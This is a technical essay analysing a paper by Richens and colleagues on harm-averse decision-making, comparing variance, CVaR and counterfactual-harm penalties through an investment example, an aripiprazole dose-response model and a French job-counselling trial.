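The default action is to leave the investment alone, which means scaling it by 1. Alice's utility is the number of dollars she receives. If the assistant's trades are too small to move the market, Y is the same whatever the assistant does, and we can calculate the harm of each option from the distribution of Y alone.

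| Option | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Scale by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 | $2,058 |
| Add $10 | $110 | $100 | $0 | $10 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $51 | $31 |

The trade leaves Alice $10 better off however the market moves. Richens and colleagues call this case the assistant paradox because an assistant with standard risk aversion never makes the trade.

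### Three rules for the assistant

An assistant that maximises expected return scales the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A second assistant maximises the expected return minus λ times the variance. This is the approach of portfolio theory, and researchers still build learning agents on it. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), for example, adopts the same objective for reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error. Scaling by K multiplies the mean by K and the variance by K², while a certain $10 leaves the variance unchanged. The scores are therefore

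- scaling: 100K − 10,000λK²
- adding $10: 110 − 10,000λ
- cancelling: 80

When λ is above 0.00025, the best K is 1/(200λ), which gives a score of 1/(4λ). This is higher than the score of 80 for cancelling as long as λ is below 0.003125. The trade beats cancelling only when λ is below 0.003, and scaling beats the trade at all of those values. At λ = 0.003, the trade scores 80 and scaling by 1.67 scores 83.3. As λ rises, the assistant scales the investment by less and less until K reaches 1.6, and then cancels it without ever making the trade.

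The result is less robust than it looks. By our own calculation, the assistant would make the trade at some values of λ if the trade added more than $11.25 or if cancelling returned less than about $77.90.

Cancelling may also be reasonable. Even with the extra $10, Alice has a 14% chance of a negative return, and many people would rather have a certain $80. If Alice is one of them, her utility is not simply the number of dollars she receives, and an assistant that cancels may be doing what she wants. The example counts against a variance penalty when a designer adds it as a safety measure for a client who doesn't mind the risk.

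The third assistant maximises the harm-penalised utility. The trade does no harm, so it scores 110 whatever the value of λ. Scaling up leaves Alice worse off only when Y is negative, which happens about 16% of the time, and the average of max(0, −Y) is $8.33. The expected harm of scaling by K is therefore 8.33(K − 1), and the score is

100K − 8.33λ(K − 1)

This score is linear in K. It increases with K when λ is below 12.0, so the best K is then 20, which gives a score of 2,000 − 158.3λ. That is higher than 110 when λ is below about 11.9. For any larger λ, the assistant makes the trade. It never cancels the investment or scales it down, because either option would lower the expected return and do harm.

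Richens and colleagues make three slips in the appendix where they derive these choices, but correcting them doesn't change the conclusion. First, for K below 1, they give the expected harm as 59.9(1 − K), when it should be 108.3(1 − K). Scaling down costs Alice (1 − K)Y whenever Y is positive, and the average of max(0, Y) is $108.3. Their general formula gives this number as 24.2 + 84.1, but they printed the result of 84.1 − 24.2. Second, a sign error makes their expression for the harm of cancelling come to $30.7, which is the expected benefit. The harm is $50.7, and benefit minus harm is then −$20, which matches the fall in expected return from $100 to $80. Third, they give the best K for λ above 12 as 0, when it is 1.

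### Why the harm-averse assistant still gambles

An assistant with λ = 11 scales Alice's investment by 20, even though it seems very cautious in requiring $12 of extra benefit for each extra dollar of harm. She then has a 16% chance of losing money, with an average loss of about $1,050 when she does. In the worst 5% of cases, she loses $2,125 on average. The assistant accepts this because scaling up brings $13 of benefit for every dollar of harm, whether K is 2 or 20.

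Economists know this problem from their work on positively homogeneous risk measures, which double whenever the position doubles. CVaR, which they often call expected shortfall, is one of these. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, propose that if a position can lose money at all, a good measure should classify it as unacceptable once it is large enough. They show that CVaR generally fails this test, because large gains can keep offsetting large losses as the position grows. The harm-penalised utility behaves the same way because expected harm is proportional to K − 1, so if λ is low enough for the assistant to want to scale up at all, the penalty never makes a position too large to accept.

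Without the limit of 20, an assistant with λ below 12 would have no best choice, since a larger K would always score higher. Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, study the corresponding problem in portfolio selection, where there may be no efficient portfolio. They prove that this can happen under any positively homogeneous risk measure that is less conservative than considering only the worst possible outcome.

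Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, consider a trader who benefits from gains but has limited liability for losses. In some markets, a cap on CVaR doesn't restrain such a trader at all. A limit based on a concave utility function does restrain the trader if the penalty for losses eventually grows faster than the losses, as it does when the penalty is the loss raised to any power above 1.

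The same remedy works for harm. Suppose the assistant squares each harm before averaging and weights the result by w. We calculate that the penalty for scaling up is then 753w(K − 1)², and the best K is 1 + 0.066/w. As w rises, the assistant scales the investment up by less, and it makes the trade once w is above about 0.33.

Gambling looks attractive partly because the example doesn't charge Alice for the extra $1,520 needed to scale an $80 investment by 20. If she has to supply the money, each extra unit of investment earns her only $20 on average and does $30.7 of expected harm. By our calculations, the harm-averse assistant then gambles only when λ is below about 0.63, and the variance-averse assistant takes the free $10 when λ is between about 0.0004 and 0.0026. At higher values, the variance-averse assistant shrinks the investment instead. The claim that no variance penalty makes the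 assistant take the free $10 therefore depends on the extra investment being free, although strong penalties still lead it to turn the $10 down.

### Tail fractions and thresholds

Richens and colleagues compare harm only with variance. The table gives our own calculations of the three downside measures for the same options.

| | Leave alone | Scale by 20 | Add $10 | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
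| CVaR (worst 5%) | −$106 | −$2,125 | −$96 | $80 |
| CVaR (worst 50%) | $20 | $404 | $30 | $80 |
| Probability of less than $0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Probability of less than $90 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 42.1% | 100% |
| Downside variance (target $0) | 753 | 301,000 | 602 | 0 |

For a normal distribution, CVaR is the mean minus c standard deviations, where c depends only on the tail fraction α and is 2.06 for the worst 5% and 0.80 for the worst 50%. Since Alice's mean and standard deviation are equal, scaling by K gives a CVaR of 100K(1 − c). An assistant that maximises CVaR alone therefore scales by 20 when α is above roughly 40% and cancels when it is lower. It never makes the trade, even though the trade raises CVaR by $10 at every α.

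A small tail fraction therefore prevents the gamble. Armstrong and Brigo reach a similar view of markets with normally distributed returns. For the worst 1%, the multiple is 2.665, and they consider it unrealistic for an investment of a year or less to offer that much expected gain per unit of risk. However, they show that a cap on CVaR is ineffective at every tail fraction in the Black–Scholes model, a standard model for pricing options. When they tested options on the S&P 500 share index, whether the cap worked depended heavily on which probability model they fitted to the data, and with some plausible models it failed even for very small tail fractions.

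Minimising the shortfall probability makes the assistant's choice change even more abruptly. With a threshold of $0, the assistant cancels, although scaling the investment to nothing would do equally well by this criterion and leave Alice with $0 instead of $80. With a threshold of $90, cancelling is certain to fall short, so the assistant scales by 20. Raising the threshold from $80 to $81 is enough to switch the assistant from the safest option on the list to the most dangerous.

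An agent that cares only about reaching a threshold loses nothing by gambling when the safe option falls short, because it treats a near miss and a ruinous loss alike. Scaling by 20 also has the highest expected return for Alice, but the agent does not choose it for that reason. It would gamble at bad odds too. With a threshold of $90, it would choose a coin toss for $100 or nothing over a certain $80, although the toss is worth only $50 on average.

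Krabichler and Wunsch (2021), in *Hedging Goals*, give an example from saving for a goal. A bank account pays slightly less than the return an investor wants, while shares in a start-up company will either far exceed that return or lose much of their value. In practice, they say, the investor should avoid the shares altogether. But an investor who maximises the chance of reaching the goal must buy some, because the bank account alone is certain to miss it. If the account's log return is 0.01 below the goal, putting 0.6% of the money into the start-up is enough to reach the goal when the start-up succeeds. Investing everything gives the same chance of success, so the criterion ranks the two choices equally. They also describe an investor who can keep adjusting the portfolio. As the deadline approaches, this investor borrows more and more to reach the goal, and ends up either reaching it or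 going bankrupt.

The result has an older counterpart in the mathematics of gambling. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) attributes it to Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. If the odds of each round are even or worse, a gambler who wants the best chance of reaching a target should play boldly, staking everything or, if less is needed, just enough to reach the target. Suppose a gambler has $25, wants $100, and wins each even-money bet with probability 0.45. Bold play succeeds only if the first two bets both win, and the chance of that is about 20%. With $1 bets, the chance of success is about 3 in 10 million, because the casino's advantage accumulates over many small bets.

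A survival limit can have a similar effect. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent chooses between a certain payoff of 1 and a coin toss that pays 10 or −10. The certain payoff is safer and better on average. But if the agent's task ends when it runs out of resources, it may not bear the full loss, so it can score higher by choosing the toss.

Weighting misses by their size does not always prevent such gambles. Krabichler and Wunsch show that, in an idealised market with continuous trading and no trading costs, an investor who can't reach a goal safely will follow the same all-or-nothing policy whether minimising the average shortfall or maximising the chance of success. The policy changes only when the investor minimises the average of the shortfall raised to a power above 1, as with downside variance.

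Goals also seem to encourage gambling in language models. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in an investment game. In each round, a model could leave safely or choose one of three gambles, all of which lose money on average. When the prompt asked the models to set their own profit goal, the share of games ending in bankruptcy rose from about 19% to about 36%. The models also chose the highest-variance gamble more often, even though its expected loss was the same as that of the lowest-variance gamble. Telling the models to maximise their reward had no such effect. The models' behaviour only partly resembles that of an agent with a fixed threshold, which would stop once it reached the threshold. With the goal prompt, the models raised their targets during play in almost half of the games.

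### Penalising only the risk that the assistant adds

Downside variance with a target of $0 gives the assistant a reason to make the trade that ordinary variance does not. The extra $10 shrinks every loss, so it cuts downside variance from 753 to 602. If the assistant subtracts w times the downside variance from the expected return, the scores are

- scaling: 100K − 753wK²
- adding $10: 110 − 602w
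- cancelling: 80

We calculate that the assistant makes the trade when w is between about 0.038 and 0.050. It scales the investment at lower weights and cancels at higher ones.

This result depends on the target being fixed. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) defines a similar measure, semi-variance, by the squared shortfall below the mean. The trade raises the mean along with every outcome, so semi-variance stays at 5,000, half of the ordinary variance. With a penalty on semi-variance, the assistant therefore never makes the trade, just as with a penalty on variance.

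Subtracting the default action's downside variance, so that the penalty covers only added risk, might bring the penalty closer to harm, but it doesn't change the assistant's choice. As with the two drugs, it lowers the risk of every option by the same amount, here 753, so every score rises by 753w and the order stays the same. This holds for any risk measure and any fixed baseline. A penalty on added risk changes the assistant's choice only if it is one-sided. The table compares the three penalties at w = 0.06.

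| Penalty | Best scaling | Add $10 | Cancel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downside variance | 55.3 | 73.9 | 80.0 | Cancel |
| Downside variance minus the default's | 100.5 | 119.1 | 125.2 | Cancel |
| Increases in downside variance only | 100.5 | 110.0 | 80.0 | Add $10 |

In the second row, cancelling earns a bonus of 45.2 for removing the market risk that Alice herself took on, which outweighs the $30 by which cancelling falls short of the trade. The one-sided penalty removes this bonus, so cancelling scores 80. Scaling up scores 100K − 753w(K² − 1) under this penalty. The best such score falls below the trade's 110 once w exceeds about 0.043, so the assistant makes the trade at every weight above that.

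The one-sided penalty works here because it doesn't reward the assistant for removing risk it didn't create. The penalty is zero for the default action, and it can lower the scores of other actions but never raise them, so no action with a lower expected return than the default can be chosen. Richens and colleagues highlight this property in their harm-averse assistant. The trade also incurs no penalty, because an action that never leaves Alice worse off can't increase the shortfall probability or downside variance, and it can't lower CVaR.

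A one-sided penalty stops the assistant from cancelling, but being one-sided isn't enough to stop the gamble. Scaling up leaves the probability of a return below $0 at 15.9%, so an assistant with a one-sided penalty on that probability scales by 20 however large the weight. A one-sided penalty on CVaR over the worst 10% leads to the trade only at weights above about 1.3. Just below that, the assistant still scales by 20, because this penalty, like expected harm, is proportional to K − 1. Squaring the losses makes the assistant reduce K gradually as the weight rises. A one-sided penalty on ordinary variance also leads to the trade at weights above about 0.0032, but added variance fails in the case of the antipsychotic drug.

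An assistant that gives no credit for reductions in risk may keep a client in a risky investment for a small average gain. Suppose the trade were unavailable and cancelling returned $99. The one-sided assistant would leave the investment alone, and Alice would face a 16% chance of losing money for an average gain of $1. The harm-averse assistant would do the same, because cancelling harms Alice whenever the market does well. Neither rule suits a client who wants the assistant to reduce the risks she already has.

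Whether those risks are the assistant's responsibility depends on how one defines harm. Richens and colleagues reject the view that people are harmed whenever they lose some of a good, because it doesn't distinguish losses caused by the assistant from losses caused by the market. The default utility of Beckers and colleagues leads to a different verdict on Alice's case. Suppose we set it at $80. The assistant could always have secured that amount by cancelling, so any return below $80 counts as harm, even if the assistant left the investment alone. By our calculation, the expected harm is $30.7 for doing nothing, $26.7 for the trade and zero for cancelling, so an assistant that only minimised harm would cancel. These figures are the average shortfall below $80, which depends only on each option's own distribution. On this definition, a downside measure is therefore an exact substitute for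 harm in Alice's case.

The default action matters just as much. If Alice had told the assistant to keep her money in cash unless it found something better, cancelling would be the natural default. The harm-averse assistant would then scale by 20 when λ is below about 10.7 and cancel when it is higher, without ever making the trade. The one-sided penalty on downside variance would also lose its advantage. Because cash has no downside variance, every risky option would add risk, and the penalty would be the same as an ordinary one.

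Even with the original default, the one-sided penalty and the harm penalty agree about the trade partly because both outcomes depend on the same market. Suppose that instead of adding $10, the assistant moved Alice's money into a different investment, with the same standard deviation, a mean of $110 and returns unrelated to the first. Her return would have the same distribution as with the trade, so every one-sided penalty on added risk would still be zero. But the old investment would often have done better than the new one, and the expected harm would be about $52. A harm-averse assistant choosing between switching and leaving the money where it was would refuse to switch at any λ above 0.19. Most investors would probably want the switch, which offers a higher average return for the same risk, so the one-sided penalty seems the better guide here.

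## An antipsychotic dose chosen by penalising variance

A doctor who prescribes aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, has to choose a dose. Richens and colleagues use this choice to test harm aversion on a model fitted to real trials, with a dose of zero as the default action. At first, penalising variance has much the same effect as penalising harm, since both lead to a slightly lower dose. They then alter the patient population and argue that the variance penalty becomes harmful. Their conclusion holds under one account of how patients differ and fails under another, although both accounts predict the same trial results.

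### The dose-response curve

Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, pooled five randomised trials of aripiprazole with almost 1,600 patients. The trials recorded how far each patient improved on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which adds up 30 symptom ratings from 1 to 7. Richens and colleagues take this improvement as the patient's utility, and model it as

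Y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε₀

Here a is the dose in milligrams a day and ε₀ is noise unrelated to the drug. The function f is a spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly, in this case at 0, 10 and 30 mg:

f(a) = [ a³ − 1.5 max(0, a − 10)³ + 0.5 max(0, a − 30)³ ] / 900

The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ are normally distributed, θ₁ with a mean of 0.937 and a variance of 0.03, and θ₂ with a mean of −1.156 and a variance of 0.10. The θ₁ term makes improvement rise with the dose, and the θ₂ term bends the curve back down. The average improvement over no treatment peaks at 19.3 mg, where f is 6.65 and the improvement is 0.937 × 19.3 − 1.156 × 6.65, or about 10.4 points.

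At a dose of zero both drug terms vanish, so the untreated outcome is just ε₀. The individual effect is therefore θ₁a + θ₂f(a). It is normally distributed, and its mean and standard deviation are

μ = 0.937a − 1.156f(a)

σ = √( 0.03a² + 0.10f(a)² )

Because the effect is normal, expected harm has a closed formula, which we can write as

E[h | a] = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. At 19.3 mg, σ is 3.95 and μ/σ is 2.63, so expected harm is 3.95 × 0.01244 − 10.40 × 0.00422, or about 0.005 points. The harm rate is Φ(−μ/σ), about 0.4%.

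The table gives our own calculations for three doses.

| Dose | Average effect | Standard deviation of effects | Harm rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3 mg | 10.19 | 3.15 | 0.06% | 0.0005 |
| 17.3 mg | 10.31 | 3.40 | 0.12% | 0.0012 |
| 19.3 mg | 10.40 | 3.95 | 0.42% | 0.0052 |

An agent that ignores harm chooses 19.3 mg. Richens and colleagues report that an agent with λ = 100 chooses 17.3 mg, and they consider such a large λ appropriate because medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. They also report that a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average effect by only 2%. We calculate that this dose is about 16.3 mg.

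Large relative reductions in harm are easy to find near the top of a dose-response curve, where the average effect hardly changes with the dose but the spread of effects keeps growing. In absolute terms, the 90% cut reduces harm by about 0.005 points and lowers the average improvement by 0.2 points, on a scale that runs from 30 to 210. An agent would prefer 16.3 mg to 19.3 mg only if its λ were above about 44.

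### What the variances measure

The calculated harm is so small because the variances behind it, 0.03 and 0.10, are squared standard errors from Crippa and Orsini's analysis. They measure uncertainty about the pooled average curve after five trials, but Richens and colleagues use them as the spread of effects among patients. Fifty more trials would shrink the standard errors, and the calculated harm with them, even if the drug still made just as many patients worse.

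Richens and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that θ₁ and θ₂ are independent, whereas Crippa and Orsini estimate a covariance of −0.05 between their estimates of the two coefficients. Crippa and Orsini's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 1.5 points at both 15 and 20 mg. Without the covariance, the standard error rises from 2.8 points at 15 mg to 4.1 at 20 mg. That rise leads the harm-averse agent to choose a lower dose, so most of the effect on the dose comes from assuming independence. With the covariance included, expected harm at 19.3 mg is practically zero.

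The estimate of the best dose has also changed. Furukawa, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, analysed 12 studies of aripiprazole in adults, with 3,228 participants. They found that the benefit levels off between 8 and 12 mg a day, and that 10.2 mg achieves 95% of the maximum effect. Placing the spline's knots differently puts the plateau anywhere from 10 to 20 mg, so the estimate is not very firm. But a doctor who accepts it has a good reason to stay well below 19.3 mg even without any aversion to counterfactual harm, because adverse events, which the model leaves out, increase with the dose.

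So 17.3 mg is not a dose to recommend to anyone. The model is still useful for seeing what a variance penalty does, because we can calculate everything in it.

### When added variance measures harm

Write D for the individual effect. The outcome under treatment is the untreated outcome plus the effect, Y_a = Y_ā + D, and the variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance. Subtracting the variance of the untreated outcome gives

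Var(Y_a) − Var(Y_ā) = Var(D) + 2Cov(Y_ā, D)

The left side is the added variance, which any trial can estimate. Neither term on the right is observable, because both depend on the coupling. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (Volkmann, 2020) derives this equation for psychiatric trials, where researchers had been comparing the spread of outcomes in the two arms to judge whether a drug affects some patients more than others.

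If the covariance is zero, the added variance equals the variance of individual effects. The covariance is zero when patients who would do well untreated gain as much from the drug, on average, as those who would do badly. If the effects are also normally distributed, expected harm depends only on their mean and variance, so an agent could calculate it exactly from trial data.

The dose-response model meets both conditions. The untreated outcome, ε₀, is independent of the effect, which depends only on θ₁ and θ₂. The added variance is therefore σ², which is 11.1 at 17 mg and 15.6 at 19.3 mg. Richens and colleagues compare the harm-averse agent with one that maximises E[Y_a] − β Var(Y_a), and note that the second agent also selects less harmful doses. We calculate that with β at about 0.05, the second agent chooses 17.3 mg, the same dose as the harm-averse agent with λ = 100.

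Without the normality condition, the same mean and variance can imply different amounts of harm. Suppose a drug improves half the patients' outcomes by 20 points and has no effect on the other half, whatever their untreated outcomes. The effects have a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, and nobody is harmed. Normally distributed effects with the same mean and variance would leave 16% of patients worse off, with an expected harm of 0.83. If we know that effects are independent of untreated outcomes, we can distinguish the two cases with a large enough trial, because the distribution of treated outcomes will have a different shape in each.

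The covariance is a harder problem because it can hide variation in the effects. Ana's and Ben's outcomes have a variance of 100 with or without treatment, so the added variance is zero. In the parallel model, the variance of the effects and the covariance are both zero too. In the crossed model, the effects have a variance of 400, and the covariance is −200 because the person who would do worse without treatment gains more from it. Doubling the covariance gives −400, which exactly cancels the variance of the effects.

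Volkmann shows that the standard deviation of the effects lies between the difference and the sum of the standard deviations of the outcomes in the two arms. If outcomes are equally spread in both arms, it could be anywhere from zero, with the same effect for everyone, to twice the standard deviation of the untreated outcomes. *Beyond Conditional Averages* (2022) concludes that trial data can't determine the variance of the effects without an untestable assumption about how effects depend on untreated outcomes.

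The data can sometimes show that the convenient assumption is false. A variance can't be negative, so if added variance is negative, the covariance must be negative too. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) credits this observation to Stephen Raudenbush and Howard Bloom. When added variance is positive or zero, this check can't rule out the assumption, but the covariance may still be far from zero.

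### Patients who vary more without treatment

Richens and colleagues shift the population by adding a noise term:

Y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε₀ + η(10 − 0.5a)

The variable η has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and it is independent of the other terms. It adds 10η to the outcomes of untreated patients, which makes those outcomes vary more. Its effect shrinks as the dose rises and disappears at 20 mg. It could represent the natural ups and downs of the illness, which the drug suppresses. The average outcome at each dose is unchanged.

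In the untreated group the new term adds 10² = 100 to the variance. At 17 mg it adds (10 − 8.5)² = 2.25. The added variance at 17 mg is therefore

11.06 + 2.25 − 100 = −86.7

At 19.3 mg the same calculation gives −84.3. Patients on the drug now have outcomes that are better on average and more predictable, so judged by variance, the drug makes everyone safer.

An agent that penalises variance responds to the new noise by raising the dose, because a higher dose suppresses more of it. With β at about 0.05, the agent moves from 17.3 mg to 18.1 mg. We calculate that its choice lies between 16.7 and 19.3 mg for any β above zero. It chooses 17 mg when β is about 0.48.

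A one-sided penalty on added variance has no effect in this population. Added variance is negative at every dose up to 30 mg, so the penalty is always zero and the agent takes 19.3 mg however large the penalty's weight. For Alice's investment, the one-sided penalty prevented the assistant from cancelling to remove a risk that was already there. Here, it does not count any new variation the drug creates, because the drug reduces another source of variation by more.

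Whether the drug creates new variation depends on how we read the equation. Richens and colleagues state that, in the shifted population, the variance-penalising agent's dose is both less effective on average and more harmful than 19.3 mg for every β above zero, which would make it strictly harmful. They say this is simple to check, but the answer depends on a step in their derivation of the harm formula.

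### Separate and merged noise

Taken as written, the equation has separate sources of noise. A patient has one value of η, which affects how they fare with and without the drug, and unrelated values of θ₁ and θ₂, which determine their response to the drug itself. Going from no treatment to dose a changes the η term from 10η to (10 − 0.5a)η, so the effect on the patient is

D = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) − 0.5aη

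The variance of D is σ² + 0.25a². At 17 mg that is 11.06 + 72.25 = 83.3, compared with 11.1 before the shift. Individual effects vary far more than they did, even though added variance has dropped. Added variance also includes twice the covariance Cov(10η, −8.5η) = −85, so it is 83.3 − 170 = −86.7. The covariance is negative because patients who would have done unusually well untreated lose most of that advantage on the drug.

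With a mean of 10.28 and a standard deviation of 9.13, the formula gives an expected harm of 0.59 at 17 mg. At 19.3 mg, the variance of the effects is 15.59 + 93.12 = 108.7 and the expected harm is 0.87. Expected harm rises with the dose throughout the range from 16.7 to 19.3 mg, so the claim fails for every β.

The claim holds if we merge the noise terms. To obtain their formula for the original model, Richens and colleagues replace the random parts of θ₁a and θ₂f(a) with a single noise term that has the same total variance. This changes nothing when the comparison is with a dose of zero, because both parts vanish there. If we merge η in the same way, the model becomes

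Y = μ + s(a)e + ε₀, where s(a) = √( σ² + (10 − 0.5a)² )

and e is one standard normal variable per patient. Every dose has the same outcome distribution as before. But the merged term no longer vanishes at a dose of zero, where s is 10, and merging changes the coupling. A patient with a high e now does well untreated and also responds well to the drug, which makes up for part of the advantage that the drug removes.

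At 17 mg, s is √13.31 = 3.65, so the effect is 10.28 − 6.35e, with a standard deviation of 6.35 and an expected harm of 0.14. At 19.3 mg, s is 3.96, the standard deviation is 6.04 and the expected harm is 0.10. The lower dose now has a smaller average effect and more expected harm, as Richens and colleagues state. They probably applied their formula to the merged model, though they don't show the calculation.

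| | 17 mg | 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 10.28 | 10.40 |
| Added variance | −86.7 | −84.3 |
| Variance of effects, separate noise | 83.3 | 108.7 |
| Expected harm, separate noise | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Variance of effects, merged noise | 40.3 | 36.4 |
| Expected harm, merged noise | 0.14 | 0.10 |

With separate noise, the variance-penalising agent's choice of 17 mg looks sensible. The agent gives up 0.12 points of average improvement to avoid 0.28 points of expected harm. Any agent with a harm aversion above about 0.43 would accept that trade. With merged noise, the same choice is strictly harmful. Trial results can't show whether the noise is separate or merged. The slip doesn't affect the general theorem on distributional shifts, because its proof uses other models.

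An agent that penalises expected harm directly must choose between the two models, and the choice matters far more for it than for the variance-penalising agent. We calculated the best dose up to 30 mg in the shifted population.

| Harm aversion | Separate noise | Merged noise |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 19.3 mg | 19.3 mg |
| λ = 10 | 11.6 mg | 23.4 mg |
| λ = 100 | 2.5 mg | 26.1 mg |

Harm aversion lowers the dose in the model with separate noise and raises it in the model with merged noise. With merged noise, higher doses bring s closer to its untreated value of 10, so each patient's outcome under treatment follows their untreated outcome more closely. An agent with λ = 100 that assumes merged noise prescribes 26.1 mg and expects to do almost no harm. If the noise is actually separate, about a quarter of its patients do worse than they would have done untreated, and expected harm is 2.2 points,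 more than twice that of an agent that ignores harm and prescribes 19.3 mg.

These are not the only two possibilities. Richens and colleagues keep ε₀ separate, but the data don't require this. Suppose ε₀ has a standard deviation of 25 points, roughly the value observed in the aripiprazole trials. If we merge ε₀ with the other terms too, the effects at 17 mg have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points and expected harm is practically zero. If we instead pair the best untreated outcomes with the worst treated ones, the standard deviation is 52 points and expected harm is about 16 points.

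*Estimating Aleatoric Uncertainty in the Causal Treatment Effect* (2026) instead assumes that a person's two potential outcomes are uncorrelated once we know their relevant characteristics. If we applied this assumption here with no characteristics recorded, expected harm at 17 mg would be about 10 points. The paper defends the assumption with the example of a vaccine, whose effectiveness we wouldn't expect to vary with people's unvaccinated outcomes once we know all their risk factors. But if the effect is unrelated to the untreated outcome, the two potential outcomes are positively correlated wherever untreated outcomes still vary, so the example fits the original dose-response model better than it fits the paper's own assumption.

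### Evidence from antipsychotic trials

The shifted population has some support in the trials that Crippa and Orsini pooled, where patients on aripiprazole varied about as much as patients on placebo. In the largest trial, the standard deviation was 26.1 points on placebo and 25.9 at 20 mg. But one trial can't reliably detect an added variance as small as the 15.6 that the original model implies at 19.3 mg. With about 100 patients in each arm, we estimate that the difference between the variances has a standard error of roughly 135.

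According to *Understanding variability*, a review of meta-analyses, one meta-analysis of 17,202 patients found that changes in symptoms varied significantly less on antipsychotics than on placebo. Researchers took such findings to mean that the drugs help everyone by about the same amount. A penalty that applies only to added variance would treat the drugs as free of risk.

McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, went back to the same trials and questioned the assumption behind that reading. Similar variances imply similar effects only if the drug's effect has a zero or positive correlation with how much a patient improves on placebo. They expected a negative correlation, since someone who improves a great deal on placebo has less room to improve further. They estimated it in three ways:

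- For patients who took placebo and later switched to a drug, they compared the improvement in each period. The correlation was −0.62.
- They predicted each patient's drug effect from age, gender and initial severity, and compared it with the patient's improvement on placebo. The correlation was −0.32.
- They compared average placebo improvement with average drug effect across 66 trials. The correlation was −0.39.

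They then put the most cautious figure, −0.32, into Volkmann's equation. If outcomes vary equally in both arms, the treatment effects have a standard deviation 0.64 times that of the placebo outcomes. Across the trials, this standard deviation was about 13.5 points, and the average benefit was 8.6 points. On these figures, a quarter of patients gain at least 17.7 points from the drug, while another quarter do at least half a point worse than they would on placebo. If the effects are normally distributed, we calculate an expected harm of about 2.1 points, roughly 400 times the expected harm at 19.3 mg in the original dose-response model.

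Two of the methods that McCutcheon and colleagues used are probably biased towards a negative correlation, although the researchers see no reason to think so. In the patients who switched, the score at the end of the placebo period is used to calculate both the improvement on placebo and the later drug effect. If a patient happens to score too well on that day, the placebo improvement looks larger and the drug effect looks smaller. The comparison across trials has the same problem, because the average outcome on placebo is part of both numbers. The estimate of −0.32 avoids this, but it captures only the differences in effect that three patient characteristics can predict.

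If the true correlation were zero and the two arms varied equally, every patient would gain 8.6 points and nobody would be harmed. A doctor who penalises added variance as a stand-in for harm assumes a correlation of zero, usually without saying so. Penalising expected harm also requires a value for the correlation, because the structural causal model includes one. Patients who take both placebo and the drug, at different times, provide some evidence about the correlation, but only if their illness would have responded to the drug the same way in either period.

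## A job-search programme that helps on average

McCutcheon and colleagues used patients' characteristics to predict how much an antipsychotic would help them. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) uses the same kind of information to check whether a policy that helps on average hurts part of the population. The measure is again CVaR, applied to individual effects instead of outcomes.

The data come from a large randomised experiment with unemployed people in France, which the economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Marc Gurgand reported in 2014. Participants had access to the standard employment service, intensive counselling from a public agency, or similar counselling from private agencies. Kallus imagines a policymaker who is thinking of replacing existing private counselling with public counselling, so private counselling is the default action. The outcome is 1 if a person finds work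 within six months and 0 otherwise. Some people declined the counselling, so the study measures the effect of offering it.

The switch raises the re-employment rate by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. Kallus describes this as a 4.9% increase, which implies that about 25% of people found work under the private programme and 26% under the public one. A policymaker might well accept the switch, especially if it saved money.

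Kallus then estimates how the effect varies with characteristics recorded beforehand, including age, education, work experience, number of children, region and national origin. Kallus ranks people by their predicted effect and estimates the average effect on the lowest 1%, 2% and so on up to the whole population. The confidence intervals widen as the fraction shrinks, but for a fraction as large as 56%, the whole 90% interval lies below zero. Kallus takes this as a strong sign that the switch could hurt a large part of the population, but that interpretation depends on what this kind of CVaR measures.

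### The worst off and the most hurt

Suppose a programme changes the outcomes of four people as follows.

| Person | Default | Programme | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Fourth | 4 | 1 | −3 |

Under either action, one person has each of the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4. The outcome distribution is the same, so shortfall probability, CVaR and downside variance are also the same, whatever their settings. But the fourth person loses 3, so the harm rate is 25% and expected harm is 3/4 = 0.75.

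The CVaR of outcomes averages the outcomes of the people who end up worst off. Over the worst 25%, it is 1 under both actions, but the worst-off person is the first under the default and the fourth under the programme. The CVaR of individual effects averages the effects on the people whom the programme hurts most, where each effect compares a person's outcome under the programme with the same person's outcome under the default.

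| Tail fraction | CVaR of outcomes, default | CVaR of outcomes, programme | CVaR of individual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |
| 75% | 2 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

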